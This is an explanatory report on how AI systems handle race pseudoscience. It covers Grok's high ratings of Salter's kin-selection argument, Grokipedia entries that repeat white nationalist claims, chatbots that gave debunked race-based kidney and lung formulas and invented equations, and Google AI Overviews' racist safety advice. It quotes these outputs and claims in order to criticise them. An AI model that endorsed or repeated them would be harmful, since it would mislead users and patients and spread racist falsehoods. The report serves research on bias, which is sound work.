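Every model scored both control statements correctly under the same instructions, with averages of 95 to 100 for the true one and 0 to 5 for the false one. A general inability to judge claims about evolution therefore cannot explain a high score for the Salter statement. But both controls were easy, and neither mixed accepted science with an unsupported extension. They cannot show whether a model that gave the Salter statement a high score would do the same for any half-true claim or only for claims about ethnicity.

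The first two rounds, between 27 October and 11 November 2025, were exploratory and covered one model from each company. The researchers expanded the test to about 20 model versions in late November and 24 in February 2026. They ran each version 20 to 30 times through its API, with the randomness setting at zero. They also tested some models by hand on the public websites, which is how most people use them. They used two accounts per model and started a new chat for each run.

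The design lacked a plain-language version of the argument and tested only one pseudoscientific statement, and more runs would not have fixed either limit. The statement was Salter's argument that all peoples evolved to favour their own. This differs from the hereditarian claim that some peoples are innately more intelligent, and a model could handle one of these claims well and the other badly.

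### The ratings

The table shows average scores for the Salter statement.

| Model | Programming interface, November 2025 | Programming interface, February 2026 | Website, February 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 74.8 | 75.0 | 5.5 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning | 50.5 | 48.8 | 19.0 |
| Grok 4 | 24.2 | 24.2 | 33.7 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 15.0 | 15.0 | 35.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 15.0 | 15.0 | 17.0 |
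| GPT-5.2 | Not tested | 20.0 | 20.6 |

The high scores came from the Fast versions of Grok, which are the default on X. Grok 4 Fast, an earlier one, scored 70 in all 20 of its November runs. But Grok 3 scored 30 and Grok 4 scored 24.2, in line with the other companies' models, so high scores are not common to all models from xAI, Grok's developer.

The reasoning variants of the Fast models, which work through a question before answering, were more sceptical on average, giving scores about 20 points lower. They were also much less consistent. In November, Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning gave the same statement scores from 25 to 70, so a user who asked only once could still have received a 70.

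The paper's summaries overstate how clearly the Fast versions differ from the other models. According to the abstract, all other models scored between 15 and 40, and the Fast versions scored two to five times higher. In the paper's table, however, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite scored 45 and the two reasoning variants scored above 50, so the smallest ratio is about 1.3. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 63.3 through its API in the first round, close to Grok's level, but only 40 a few weeks later. A change in procedure might explain this drop, since the first round was exploratory.

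### Grok's website changes twice

In the first round, Grok 4's scores on the website ranged from 10 to 92 and averaged 33.2. In the second round, they ranged from 70 to 75. Scores through the programming interface averaged 24.8 in both rounds. Scarso and colleagues call the change on the website a "silent patch". On 7 November, between the two rounds, xAI's owner Elon Musk reposted a message about an update to Grok's system prompt, the instructions a company places before every conversation. xAI published no explanation.

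The timing fits but does not establish the cause. The website may instead have started sending questions to a different model. Its new average of 71.0 was close to the 70 that Grok 4 Fast scored through the API two weeks later. The abstract also says the change happened overnight, but the two rounds were five days apart, so the data cannot show that.

Outsiders can sometimes check such changes against published system prompts. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025) reports that xAI regularly posts Grok's prompts in full and that OpenAI and Google disclosed none for their leading systems. But xAI's posted prompts may be incomplete. In July 2025 the programmer Simon Willison reported that the published versions, which xAI updated by hand, lacked a line blamed for antisemitic replies from Grok. Anthropic publishes prompts for its chat product, but they do not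 apply to its API. This is one reason the same model may answer differently in the two places.

By February, the website had changed again. Grok 4.1 Fast had averaged 71.7 there in late November, but now it averaged 5.5. All but two of its runs returned 0, and those two returned 40 and 42.

Scarso and colleagues interpret the zeros as a malfunction, partly because they came without reasoning, while the website's slower Grok modes included explanations with their scores. The missing reasoning is weak evidence, because the instructions had forbidden any explanation. The best evidence of a malfunction is a single run in which the model answered 40 and then added a 0. Alternatively, the zeros may have appeared because xAI made the website stricter about such claims.

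The gaps for other companies' models were smaller and went in both directions. In early November, GPT-4.1 scored 34.7 through the programming interface and 12.6 on the website, while in February Gemini 3 Pro scored about 21 points higher on the website. Scarso and colleagues conclude that a commercial model's stance depends on how the company deploys it and is not a stable property of the model. The website results support this, but the programming interface results support it less, because the scores of all the models in the table changed by less than two points there in three months. Grok 4.1 Fast's high score was one of the most stable results in the study.

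### Is refusing better than a low score?

Only two models refused to rate the Salter statement, and neither refused a control. Claude Opus 4.1 refused in every run on its website but gave a score of 25 in every run through the programming interface. GPT-5.1 Chat refused through the programming interface in 6 of 20 runs in November and 3 of 20 in February. In one refusal, it wrote that the statement's framing matched unsupported and socially harmful claims about the "genetic integrity" of groups.

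The refusals disappeared in later versions. GPT-5.2 Chat never refused in 20 runs, and its average score was 24.5, up from about 17 for its predecessor. At the February refusal rate of 3 in 20, the chance of no refusals would have been only about 4%. The evidence for Claude is weaker. Opus 4.5 did not refuse, but the researchers tested it only through the programming interface, where Opus 4.1 had not refused either. So the comparison depends on Opus 4.6, which gave a score of 15 on the website.

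Scarso and colleagues consider refusal the most defensible response, because answering with any number treats the statement as a neutral scientific claim. The ADL, an American group that campaigns against antisemitism, also favoured some refusals in its grading for *Six Leading AI Models Show Varied Ability to Detect and Counter Antisemitism* (2026), which covers more than 25,000 chats about antisemitic and extremist content. In one test, its researchers asked models to summarise an article denying the Holocaust and supply talking points for it. JNS's *Early enough to stop artificial intelligence from having social media's Jew-hatred problem* reports that models scored higher if they refused and explained why. That test requested propaganda, whereas someone who asks how reliable Salter's argument is wants an assessment, and a refusal may withhold the criticism they need.

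A refusal without reasons is particularly unhelpful. *Just Asking Questions* (2025) audited how older chatbots handled conspiracy theories and found that they generally countered the theories with facts. But Gemini 1.5 Flash responded to 36 of the questions with one of three nearly identical stock replies. Someone who gets a stock reply learns nothing about whether the theory is true, and may take the reply as a sign that the truth is being suppressed.

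A low score would serve most readers better than a refusal if it came with a good explanation that kin selection is real, that Salter's extension of it to ethnic groups fails, and why. Claude Opus 4.1 gave a reason for its refusals, which made them more useful than a stock reply, but the reason was more about what a score would imply than where the argument goes wrong. A score of 25 with no explanation is less informative, since a reader cannot tell whether it means "mostly false" or "a minority view with some support". There is also no obviously correct score, because the statement mixes accepted and unsupported claims.

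The study could not compare these options fairly because its instructions ruled out explanations. The "Thinking" mode on Grok's website averaged 19.0 in February and explained every score despite the instructions. The paper does not assess whether these explanations were correct, which matters more to a reader than whether the score was 15 or 25.

### Newer tests

Nobody appears to have repeated the test on models released since February 2026, so it is unknown whether current versions of Grok still rate the argument highly. The closest independent comparison is the ADL's index. According to JNS, its overall scores out of 100 were 80 for Claude, 57 for ChatGPT, 50 for DeepSeek, 49 for Gemini, 31 for Llama and 21 for Grok. Grok also comes last there, but the index combines many kinds of request and came out in January 2026, so it does not show how newer models respond.

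*Beyond Belief* (2026) also uses credibility ratings, though on other topics. Three open models rated the credibility of 250 generated narratives and 250 genuine texts on matching subjects, using a scale of 1 to 7. They rated the genuine texts only 0.38 to 0.62 points higher. According to the paper, this does not show that the models failed to spot falsehoods, because its fact-check did not establish that the generated texts were false. The models are also smaller than the leading commercial ones.

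*PseudoBench* (2026) tested whether AI research agents would write pseudoscience, rather than how they would rate it. The seven systems produced polished, persuasive reports supporting misleading claims. As with the research-misconduct requests, a model that rates a claim low might still write a paper defending it.

Grok also makes many mistakes when someone on X asks it whether a post is true, the kind of exchange that prompted Scarso and colleagues' study. For *Grok, ¿esto es real?* (2026), the Spanish fact-checking organisation Maldita.es and the University of Jaén asked Grok 766 questions about 46 viral items from the 2026 football World Cup. On average, four in ten answers were wrong, and Grok almost never cited its source.

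## Does race pseudoscience appear in answers to ordinary questions?

In 2024, a user could get race pseudoscience from an AI tool just by asking for a country's average IQ, without quoting Salter or mentioning race. The tools drew on sources that looked scholarly, even though the question contained no academic language.

### National IQ figures in AI search

Patrik Hermansson, a researcher at the anti-racism group Hope Not Hate, searched for the average IQ of different countries while investigating the revival of scientific racism. People of Color in Tech (2024) reports that Google's AI Overviews, the machine-written summaries above the search results, gave him figures derived from Richard Lynn's work. Wired confirmed this in October 2024 and found that Microsoft's Copilot and the AI search engine Perplexity also referred to Lynn when asked similar questions.

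Lynn's figures come from unrepresentative samples, but a search summary that gives only the number leaves this out. It also leaves out how much scores change over time. Scientific American's *Silicon Valley Is Reviving the Discredited and Discriminatory Idea of ‘Race Science’* reports that IQ in Kenya rose by 26.3 points between 1984 and 1998 as nutrition, health and parents' literacy improved. An undated figure for Kenya would therefore mislead readers even if it came from a representative sample.

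This is repetition without criticism, one of the five things a model may do with a false claim. Someone who reads a very low figure for an African country at the top of a search page may well assume the cause is genetic, even though a national average is not itself a hereditarian claim.

Google told Wired that it wants AI Overviews to link to high-quality content, but that the web may have little of it on some subjects, and Microsoft made a similar point. They are partly right, and academia deserves some of the blame. Rebecca Sear told Retraction Watch that Lynn's national IQ database has "absolutely no scientific merit whatsoever", yet journals have published papers based on it for more than twenty years. Even a search tool that favoured peer-reviewed sources would therefore find plenty of support for Lynn.

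Still, a shortage of good sources is a reason to withhold a figure. Google does not show an AI Overview for every search, and *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026) investigates which searches trigger one. Google could omit the overview or have it explain that nobody has reliable figures.

The usual check on such summaries, which compares their claims with the sources they cite, would not have caught the problem. Petrova (2026), in *Over 10 percent of factual claims in Google’s AI search summaries*, describes an analysis that checked AI Overviews this way and found that one in nine claims lacked support. An Overview that copies Lynn's number correctly and links to his table would pass, even though the table is wrong.

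Ordinary search results can mislead people too. Researchers at Australia's ADM+S Centre imitated the searches of people interested in conspiracy theories, and Google's ranked links included YouTube videos and Facebook posts promoting those theories. But a list of links at least shows when a claim comes from a Facebook post. A summary presents claims from different sources in the same style, and readers have to click through to find out where each came from.

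It is unclear whether the three tools still give Lynn's figures, because nobody seems to have published a repeat of Wired's searches. More recently, in January 2026, McIntire reported that the chatbots ChatGPT and Grok cited some of the fringe researchers' papers when people asked about race and intelligence. Grok had referred users on X to this research more than two dozen times that month. The papers cannot establish a genetic cause for group differences, so a reply that presents them as evidence misleads the user. The count of references does not show how many replies did this, since some may have cited a paper to explain its flaws.

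The article counted 16 papers claiming biological differences in intelligence between races, and many readers wrongly assumed that these used data from the ABCD Study, the federal child brain study. The project responds in *Good open science improves the lives of America’s youth* that none of them did. Their author had shared the data with an unauthorised associate, who then published results from it in online journals. The correction matters for the project's reputation, but it does not make the papers any sounder, and chatbots still cited them.

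### An encyclopedia written by Grok

Elon Musk's company xAI launched Grokipedia on 27 October 2025 as a rival to Wikipedia. Grok generates the entries, and each is labelled as fact-checked by Grok. Readers look up entries without writing a request, so academic language from the user cannot explain what the entries contain. The encyclopedia format itself makes them seem authoritative. The Intercept (2025) quotes a critic who thinks Musk wants to associate himself with an encyclopedia's "epistemic authority" to support his political agenda.

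Triedman and Mantzarlis (2025), in *What did Elon change?*, compared 99.8% of the site's entries with Wikipedia. They downloaded 883,858 entries within three days of the launch and matched them by title to the English Wikipedia of 28 October. They then split each article into short overlapping passages and used a language model to convert each passage into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Passages with similar meanings get similar lists, so the researchers could score how similar two passages were on a scale where 1 means an almost exact match.

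About 56% of Grokipedia's entries carried a notice that they were adapted from Wikipedia. These had an average similarity of 0.90 to the Wikipedia originals, compared with 0.77 for the remaining entries. Grok had rewritten articles on Wikipedia's list of controversial topics more heavily. Their similarity was 0.73, and 93% of them lacked the notice.

The researchers then looked at citations, using a list on which Wikipedia's editors record their judgements of 880 websites.

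| | Wikipedia | Grokipedia |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Citations to "generally reliable" sites | 12.7% | 7.7% |
| Citations to "generally unreliable" sites | 2.9% | 5.4% |
| Citations to blacklisted sites | 0.04% | 0.1% |
| Articles citing at least one blacklisted site | 0.6% | 5.5% |
| The same, for entries without the Wikipedia notice | 0.9% | 11.7% |

Grokipedia has about twice as many citations as Wikipedia, so each entry has more chances to include a bad one. That explains some of the difference in the last two rows but none in the first three, which compare shares of all citations.

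Grokipedia cited the white nationalist forum Stormfront 42 times and the conspiracy website InfoWars 34 times, while Wikipedia cited neither. Grokipedia also cited VDare, an anti-immigration website, 107 times, and Wikipedia cited it at most once. These are a tiny share of Grokipedia's citations, which total roughly 40 million, judging by the percentages in the paper. Stormfront accounts for about one in a million.

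An article about a neo-Nazi group might cite the group's own words on Stormfront to show what it believes, without endorsing them. In *Grok Shocker*, Landymore describes an entry that can't be defended this way. The entry, on the defunct neo-Nazi group National Vanguard, links to Stormfront seven times and describes the group's aims with phrases such as "advancement of peoples of European descent". That wording hides the group's belief, for which it had no evidence, that other peoples were inferior.

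Grokipedia's academic sources may matter more for race pseudoscience than Stormfront. Nineteen of the 100 websites it cites most are academic, compared with two of Wikipedia's top 100, so a Grokipedia entry can look better researched than its Wikipedia counterpart. But both rating systems that Triedman and Mantzarlis used grade whole websites, and most citations go to sites that neither system rates. They would not flag a paper based on Lynn's figures if it was on a respectable publisher's website. The researchers acknowledge that the ratings are incomplete. One of them also works part-time for Wikimedia Enterprise, which is connected to Wikipedia, but they have released their data for others to check.

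Grokipedia also cites Grok. The researchers found 1,050 links to conversations with the chatbot that users had shared publicly. One supports a statement in the introduction to the entry on the Belgian politician Guy Verhofstadt. In that conversation, a user had asked Grok to "dig up some dirt" on him, and Grok described its findings as partly speculative. If a hereditarian answer entered an entry this way, its footnote would look like independent support but would lead back to the same family of models.

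### What the entries on race contained

For The Guardian's *White nationalist talking points and racial pseudoscience*, published in November 2025, journalists read the entries on race, eugenics and well-known white nationalists. Reading the entries shows what they claim, which counting their sources does not.

Salter's argument appears in at least two of them. The entry on racial nationalism, the belief that a nation should consist of one race, appeals to evolutionary biology and claims that keeping races genetically distinct "maximizes individuals' inclusive fitness". Inclusive fitness measures reproductive success, including effects on relatives. The entry on a slogan coined by the neo-Nazi terrorist David Lane also invokes kin selection. Both entries repeat Salter's error of extending Hamilton's rule from close relatives to whole races. Grok produced the argument itself in these entries,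 which anyone might look up, whereas the fast versions of Grok that rated it highly were responding to someone else's text.

Other entries misuse real research. The entry on the "Caucasian race" cites a 2002 study by the geneticist Noah Rosenberg and colleagues, which used a computer program to sort people into genetic clusters. The entry treats one of these clusters as proof that the old racial category is biological. But the program divides people into as many clusters as the researcher requests, so its output cannot show that humanity consists of a certain number of races. Rosenberg told the Guardian that such analyses "should not be taken as support for a racial understanding" of human genetics. A reader who checked the citation would find a real paper by a respected geneticist, and would have to understand its method to see that it does not support the entry.

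The same group of entries revives racial types from before the Second World War, with detailed skull measurements for each. One claims support from more than 10,000 skulls and living people. Even a sample that large does not show that the types are natural divisions of humanity, because researchers can calculate average skull measurements for any group that someone has already defined, even one as arbitrary as people born on a Tuesday.

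Grokipedia's entries on people are less technical, and the bias often comes from a single word. According to the entry on Revilo Oliver, an antisemitic writer who died in 1994, he "demonstrated" that a competent civilisation requires racial homogeneity. He did not demonstrate this, and many countries with mixed populations are stable and prosperous. "Claimed" would have reported his opinion fairly. The entry on Kevin MacDonald, a retired psychology professor, uses euphemism. MacDonald argues that antisemitism is a logical reaction to Jewish success, an argument that blames Jews for other people's prejudice. The entry describes this as research that "focuses on applying evolutionary principles to human social behavior".

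Grokipedia's sourcing rules partly explain how such views get into its entries. Wikipedia prefers secondary sources, in which someone independent has assessed the original material. Prospect, a British magazine, explains that Grokipedia accepts people's own published statements as valid sources and interprets them itself. An extremist's description of their own work can then become the encyclopedia's description. The Guardian found that entries often dismissed the extremists' critics as biased, which doesn't address the critics' evidence.

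Most of this is endorsement, since the entries state false claims as fact. The MacDonald entry is closer to repetition without criticism. Rosenberg's study is real but does not support the claim the entry cites it for, so this use of it is close to invented support.

Kevin Bird, the biologist who tested Piffer's claims about selection, told the Guardian that he had never seen a scientific racist text as extreme as the racial nationalism entry. He was struck that it spells out the whole argument. People who write race pseudoscience usually leave the political conclusion for readers to draw, as Cofnas did in his journal articles, but the entry in this machine-written encyclopedia states it openly.

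When the Guardian asked xAI for comment, an apparently automated reply arrived within seconds. It read "Legacy Media Lies".

The Guardian's journalists chose the entries they read, so their analysis cannot show how common such material is among more than 800,000 entries. It also does not show what Grok would write without special instructions. Triedman and Mantzarlis suspect that xAI gave Grok different instructions for adapting entries than for rewriting them, and they thought some of the rewriting suggested an ideological slant in those instructions. Both investigations date from the site's first weeks, and xAI can regenerate entries at any time, so the findings may not describe the current versions.

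### Debunked medicine in clinical answers

The models tested in 2023 gave some racist medical advice, though nobody has suggested that a company instructed its model to do so. *Large language models propagate race-based medicine* (Omiye, Lester and colleagues, 2023) tested ChatGPT-3.5, GPT-4, Google's Bard and Anthropic's Claude with nine questions. Four physicians based the questions on discredited medical formulas and on false beliefs that an earlier study had found among medical trainees. The researchers asked each question five times, and two physicians checked every answer for debunked claims about race, with a third to settle disagreements.

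| Question about | What the models answered | The accurate answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Brain size | All correctly denied a difference between Black and White people | There is no such difference |
| The genetic basis of race | Nearly all answered well, but Claude added a line about "subtle genetic influences" | Genetics does not match socially defined races |
| Pain threshold | GPT-4 was right every time, but some of Claude's answers asserted a biological difference | There is no such difference |
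| Skin thickness | All gave false information about racial differences | Black and White skin is similarly thick |
| Lung capacity | All gave race-based answers when the question mentioned a Black patient | Medical research has refuted the race adjustment |
| Kidney function | All failed on at least some answers | Medical research has refuted the race adjustment |

The models did best on the most notorious claims. Chatbot developers would expect questions about race and brain size, but few people outside medicine have heard of a race adjustment for kidney function.

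That adjustment has harmed patients. Doctors estimate how well the kidneys filter blood from a person's age, sex and level of creatinine, a waste product. As *Surrogate modeling for interpreting black-box LLMs in medical predictions* (2026) explains, the standard equation used to include race as well. The 2009 version multiplied the result by 1.159 for Black patients, so an estimate of 18 became about 21. American patients generally need an estimate of 20 or below to begin accruing time on the transplant waiting list, so a Black patient could start accruing time later than a patient of another race with the same test results.

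ChatGPT-3.5 and GPT-4 sometimes used race to calculate kidney function even when the question didn't mention it. They explained this with the false claim that Black people have different muscle mass and therefore more creatinine. For lung capacity, the models gave race-based answers only when the question specified a Black man or woman. GPT-4 once stated that normal lung function is 10 to 15% lower in Black people. A doctor who believed that might take a low reading as normal and miss a lung disease.

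These answers include three of the five kinds of output. Giving the old equation without a warning is repetition, and defending it with a claim about muscle mass is endorsement. The physicians also noticed that the models had made up equations for kidney and lung function, although the study did not count these. A busy doctor would probably find an invented equation harder to spot than a racist sentence.

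Most of the claims are about bodies, not minds, so race-based medicine is related to race pseudoscience rather than a clear example of it. The questions were ordinary clinical ones, and Omiye and colleagues did not compare them with versions in plainer language. Their study shows that a model can correctly explain that race is a social construct but treat it as a biological fact when answering another question, so one good answer about race is weak evidence that its other answers are good. Some of the false claims also appeared in only a few of the five runs.

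Later studies have instead mostly tested whether a patient's race changes how a model treats them. *Evaluating and addressing demographic disparities in medical large language models*, a systematic review from 2025, found 11 studies of racial bias with mixed results. In one, GPT-3.5 invented patient histories and skewed its diagnoses by race. In another, GPT-4 recommended advanced scans less often for patients from underrepresented groups. But a third found no significant racial difference in the accuracy of GPT-4's diagnoses.

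The newer results are also mixed. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) cites an experiment in which adding demographic details to medical exam questions changed 20.3% of the answers across six models. It also cites a study of emergency triage, the sorting of patients by urgency, that compared the models' decisions with patients' outcomes. Details such as homelessness or a psychiatric history led to harmful changes in priority, but race did not. The 20.3% figure is harder to interpret because any added detail can change some answers, and a changed answer isn't necessarily worse.

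*Assessing and mitigating demographic bias in large language models for diagnostic radiology* tested three newer models, and its results for written cases are fairly reassuring. GPT-5's accuracy did not differ significantly by race. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had three significant differences and Gemini 2.5 Flash had one, all among male patients. For example, Claude was slightly less accurate for Hispanic men than for White men under one prompting method. But the study made 108 comparisons, and at the usual significance threshold about five would look significant by chance.

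A model could diagnose every group equally well and still give the old kidney equation to a student who asked for it. Asking current models the 2023 questions, several times each, would show whether they still make such errors. Developers have had three years to correct those answers, so a fair test would also need lesser-known examples of debunked medicine.

### Crude advice from AI Overviews

In August 2026 Google's AI Overviews gave racist answers that did not appear scientific. A Reddit user noticed that when people typed that they were alone with someone, the summaries varied greatly depending on that person's group. Tangermann and Christian (2026), in *Google AI Giving Staggeringly Racist “Advice” About Being Alone*, tested this for the technology site Futurism. When they searched as someone alone with an African, the Overview included advice to lock the door and call the emergency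 services if they felt unsafe. It also included a statement that being alone with someone is a concern only if you feel threatened, followed by more suggestions, such as leaving the area. A search about being alone with an Indian produced similar advice. A person's origin is not evidence that they are dangerous, and the searches had not mentioned any threat.

Google's AI Overview gave Mitra, who researches search engines, an alarming answer to a search about being alone with a Muslim, but not with a Christian or a Hindu (*Reflections on Google's AI Overview for "am alone with a muslim" query*, 2026). This suggests that Google does not treat every search about being alone with somebody as a possible call for help. In France the comparison was between nationalities, as in the Euronews headline *Coffee for a Frenchman, police for an Algerian* (2026). Imperatrice (2026), in *« Je suis avec un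 Algérien »*, repeated the experiment for the French site Numerama with several models and origins, and also found that the nationality could trigger an alarming answer.

These were small, informal tests. Mitra points out that other people reported harmful answers about other religions, and that results probably vary with the user's location and the time of the search. Google may also pick from several possible answers at random. A few searches can show that the problem was real, but not rank the groups by how badly the summaries treated them.

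The Overviews' advice is closest to endorsement among the five kinds of output, because it implied that the companion was a threat. The fit is not exact, because the Overviews did not state or assess that claim. The advice was racist, but it was not race pseudoscience because it offered no data, theory or expert to justify the alarm.

Google corrected the answers soon after they spread online. Futurism published its report on 20 August, and *Google corrige busca com IA após respostas associarem muçulmanos e nacionalidades* (Fraga, 2026) reported the correction by 25 August. Anyone could see what was wrong with the advice and prove it by changing a word and searching again. That test would not have exposed the national IQ figures, because replacing one country with another would have returned another of Lynn's numbers.

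## Why would scholarly framing change what a model says?

Google corrected its racist advice about being alone with someone within days, but a hereditarian claim in academic language is harder to recognise, so developers may be less likely to train a model against it. This is one possible reason why scholarly framing changes what a model writes, and it belongs to a list of four:

- Refusal training may teach a model to react to open hostility more than to what a request claims.
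- A model may defer to authority cues, such as a professor's name or a journal.
- A model may continue the genre it is given, so that the opening of a hereditarian article leads to more of the same article.
- Training data may tie certain styles to certain beliefs, so that a model which takes up the style also takes up the beliefs.

These explanations are compatible, and one bad answer could involve all of them.

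### Refusals and open hostility

Training can remove open racism from a model's answers but leave other racism in place. The best-known evidence is *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, 2024). The researchers showed 12 models, all now several generations old, short texts in African American English or Standard American English and measured which adjectives the models associated with the writer. The texts never mentioned the writer's race. In a separate test, the researchers asked the models about African Americans directly.

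They then compared GPT-3 with its successor GPT-3.5, which OpenAI had trained using human ratings of its answers. On a scale from −2 (very negative) to 2 (very positive), the adjectives for African Americans improved from 0.22 to 1.05. The adjectives for people who wrote in African American English hardly changed, from −1.15 to −1.03, a difference that could be due to chance. All the models also rated these writers as having lower IQs, although a dialect is no evidence of intelligence. GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 probably differed in other ways too, so human feedback may not explain all of the improvement.

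Hofmann and colleagues think the cause lies with developers, who know about open racism and so filter it from the training data and mark it down in answers. But common feedback datasets contain no examples that would teach a model to treat dialects equally. Pratyusha Ria Kalluri, one of the researchers, said in Stanford HAI's *Covert Racism in AI* (2024) that companies were "playing whack-a-mole" with the faults critics had pointed out.

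Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*, found a similar gap in eight models from 2023 and 2024. On a standard bias test, GPT-4 correctly answered that it lacked enough information on 98% of the ambiguous questions. The researchers then had the models assign each word in a list to one of two groups. An even assignment scored 0 and a perfectly stereotypical one scored 1. On average, the models showed bias on 19 of 21 stereotypes, most strongly for race. In one run, GPT-4 assigned all eight pleasant words to "white" and all eight unpleasant words to "black". Part of this result may be because the English word "black" has gloomy uses that have nothing to do with race. The bias was smaller when the test used African names instead.

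The refusals in this study are more relevant to scholarly framing than the scores. No model refused the word lists, but the models refused about 20% of the time in a second test, which asked them to make decisions about people, such as which of two candidates should apply for which job. They refused most often on topics such as guilt and weapons. Although GPT-4 had rejected the statement that women are bad at managing people in an earlier test, it tended to pick Ben over Julia to lead a management workshop. When Bai and colleagues asked GPT-4 to check its own answers for bias, it largely failed to find any.

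More recent work on dialect is less clear-cut. Abdullah and Orji (2026), in *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions*, tested ten open models on judgements about tenants, neighbours and roommates. Negative adjectives were roughly 17% more likely after a sentence in African American English than after the same sentence in standard English. This effect is small, only modestly larger than the effect of swapping trivial details such as a person's favourite colour. Kondapally, Smerdon and C. (2026), in *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, found that bias grew when they labelled the dialect. If training had made models careful whenever race was explicit, the label should have reduced the bias.

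In *Dialect vs Demographics*, Haq and Saldías (2026) measured refusals by having two models complete sentences from Wikipedia on subjects such as race, religion and politics. In some requests, the user stated that he was a Black, White or Singaporean man who worked as a sales executive. In others, he gave no such details and wrote in African American English, Singapore English or standard English. Alibaba's Qwen 3 never refused. Google's Gemma 3 evaded the task 630 times when the user stated that he was Black and 116 times when he used African American English, out of about 2,200 requests each. Haq and Saldías conclude that safety training makes models react to explicit words about identity.

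Their data only loosely support that conclusion. Of Gemma's 1,743 failures, 38 were outright refusals. The rest were evasions, such as asking for the full prompt, which look more like confusion than caution. The White and Singaporean introductions together produced 848 evasions, compared with 95 for standard English with no introduction. Many of the failures may therefore have come from adding any personal introduction, and the study had no version that gave the man's job without his race.

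None of these studies varied academic register or asked about a scientific claim. They support only a premise of the hostility explanation, that a model can pass tests for visible racism and still fail less obvious ones. The earlier results on wording are mixed. Stereotypes in polite language received low toxicity scores, and models carried out disguised requests for research misconduct that they could identify as misconduct. But Panda and Rai found that rewording harmful requests formally did not reduce refusals, although it should have if tone were the main trigger. Those requests were for content that is harmful in any tone. Race pseudoscience may be different because its proponents already write it politely, so a model may have had no hostile version to learn from.

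### Deference to authority

A model could learn to defer to authority cues without anyone intending it. Resnik (2024), in *Large Language Models Are Biased Because They Are Large Language Models*, argues that next-word training cannot separate acceptable regularities from harmful ones. His example is the word "nurse". A nurse works in healthcare by definition, often wears blue at work, and is likely to wear a dress to a formal occasion. All three are statistically true in the United States, and a model trained to match text learns them in the same way. But it would be wrong to assume that a woman in a dress at a party is more likely to be a nurse than a man in a suit.

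Citations may have a similar effect. Claims that cite a journal are probably accurate more often than claims that don't, so a model trained on millions of both could learn to agree more readily with those that do. This would make its answers more accurate on most subjects, but less accurate on race pseudoscience, which has its own journals. This is only a plausible mechanism, because Resnik does not discuss citations and his paper presents an argument rather than experimental results.

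The effect itself has better support. In the earlier tests, authority cues made GPT-4o more biased and Gemini Deep Research more credulous, but they hardly affected GPT-4o-mini and made some small models refuse more often. Deference to authority seems to depend on the model and the setting.

Formal language might also confer some authority without a name attached. Abdullah and Orji included two varieties of English from Nigeria, the formal standard and the widely spoken Pidgin. Compared with standard American English, the models associated Pidgin with more negative adjectives and the formal Nigerian variety with fewer. Both varieties are Nigerian, so nationality or race alone cannot explain the difference, which the researchers attribute to prestige.

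Their paper also reports that the advantage of formal Nigerian English became a penalty when the models judged neighbours and roommates. This appears to be a calculation error. The overall score averages the changes for good and bad adjectives without reversing the sign for the bad ones, so a person given fewer bad adjectives looks penalised. In the paper's table, the models gave the formal variety fewer bad adjectives than American English in all three settings.

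Language models produced the formal Nigerian sentences, and the tested models could predict them more easily than the American ones, which were translations of tweets. Familiarity could therefore explain the result as well as prestige could. The models were also rating people rather than claims, and a model may rate a formal writer highly without accepting the writer's claims.

### Continuing the genre

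Resnik points out that a language model by definition approximates how texts usually continue. A paper that opens with a hereditarian argument usually ends with a hereditarian conclusion, because few authors refute themselves. The most probable continuation of such an opening is therefore more of the argument, even though the argument is wrong. Later training teaches the model to answer users instead of merely extending their text, but the tendency to extend it may remain.

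Several earlier results fit this account. GPT-4o's bias grew over long conversations, and naming a task had a strong effect in the experiment by Trhlik and colleagues. Models also carried out many requests that they themselves had classified as research misconduct.

That last result helps to distinguish a model that is only continuing a genre from one that treats different claims as true because of the style. After writing a convincing hereditarian essay, the first should explain what is wrong with it when someone asks plainly whether it is right, while the second should defend it.

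### Styles that bring beliefs with them

*Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence that one feature of a text can bring unrelated beliefs with it. The researchers had Claude Opus 4 write right-leaning, left-leaning and balanced answers to 200 technical economics questions. They told it to use dry academic prose and avoid parties, politicians and culture-war topics. They checked that the answers were factually defensible, and the answers passed OpenAI's moderation. They then used each set of answers to fine-tune a separate copy of GPT-4.1, which means further training a finished model on a small set of examples.

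The copies' answers changed even on subjects far from economics. When asked about the writer Charles Murray's research, the original GPT-4.1 was dismissive, but a copy trained on right-leaning answers attributed 70 to 80% of the gap between Black and White Americans' IQ scores to genes. No study supports that figure, because heritability within a population does not show what causes a gap between populations. The left-leaning copy argued that redistributing power usually takes violence or a credible threat of it.

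To measure this, Graham and colleagues wrote 85 prompts that invited hard-right views, including race science, antisemitism and white nationalism. GPT-4.1 graded the answers from 0 (no extreme content) to 1 (fully extreme). The original model scored 0.09 and the right-leaning academic version scored 0.28. The researchers had also made conversational versions by having Claude rewrite every answer in the usual chatbot tone without changing its arguments.

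| Training answers | Academic version | Conversational version |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Right-leaning | 0.28 | 0.29 |
| Balanced | 0.28 | 0.22 |
| Left-leaning | 0.17 | 0.08 |

Academic register made no difference to the scores of the right-leaning versions, but in the other two pairs the academic version scored higher. The balanced academic version scored as high as the right-leaning one, even though its economic content was politically neutral. The grading may explain this, because an answer that neither endorsed nor opposed a hateful premise scored between 0.4 and 0.6. A model that had learned to describe everything in a neutral textbook voice would therefore look more extreme without expressing any extreme view.

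The gaps between the academic and conversational versions may also be noise. When the researchers repeated the test with five answers per prompt, the original model scored 0.14, the right-leaning academic version 0.40 and the left-leaning academic version 0.12. The right-leaning score changed by 0.12 between rounds, more than any gap between academic and conversational versions in the table. The repeat did not include the conversational economics models.

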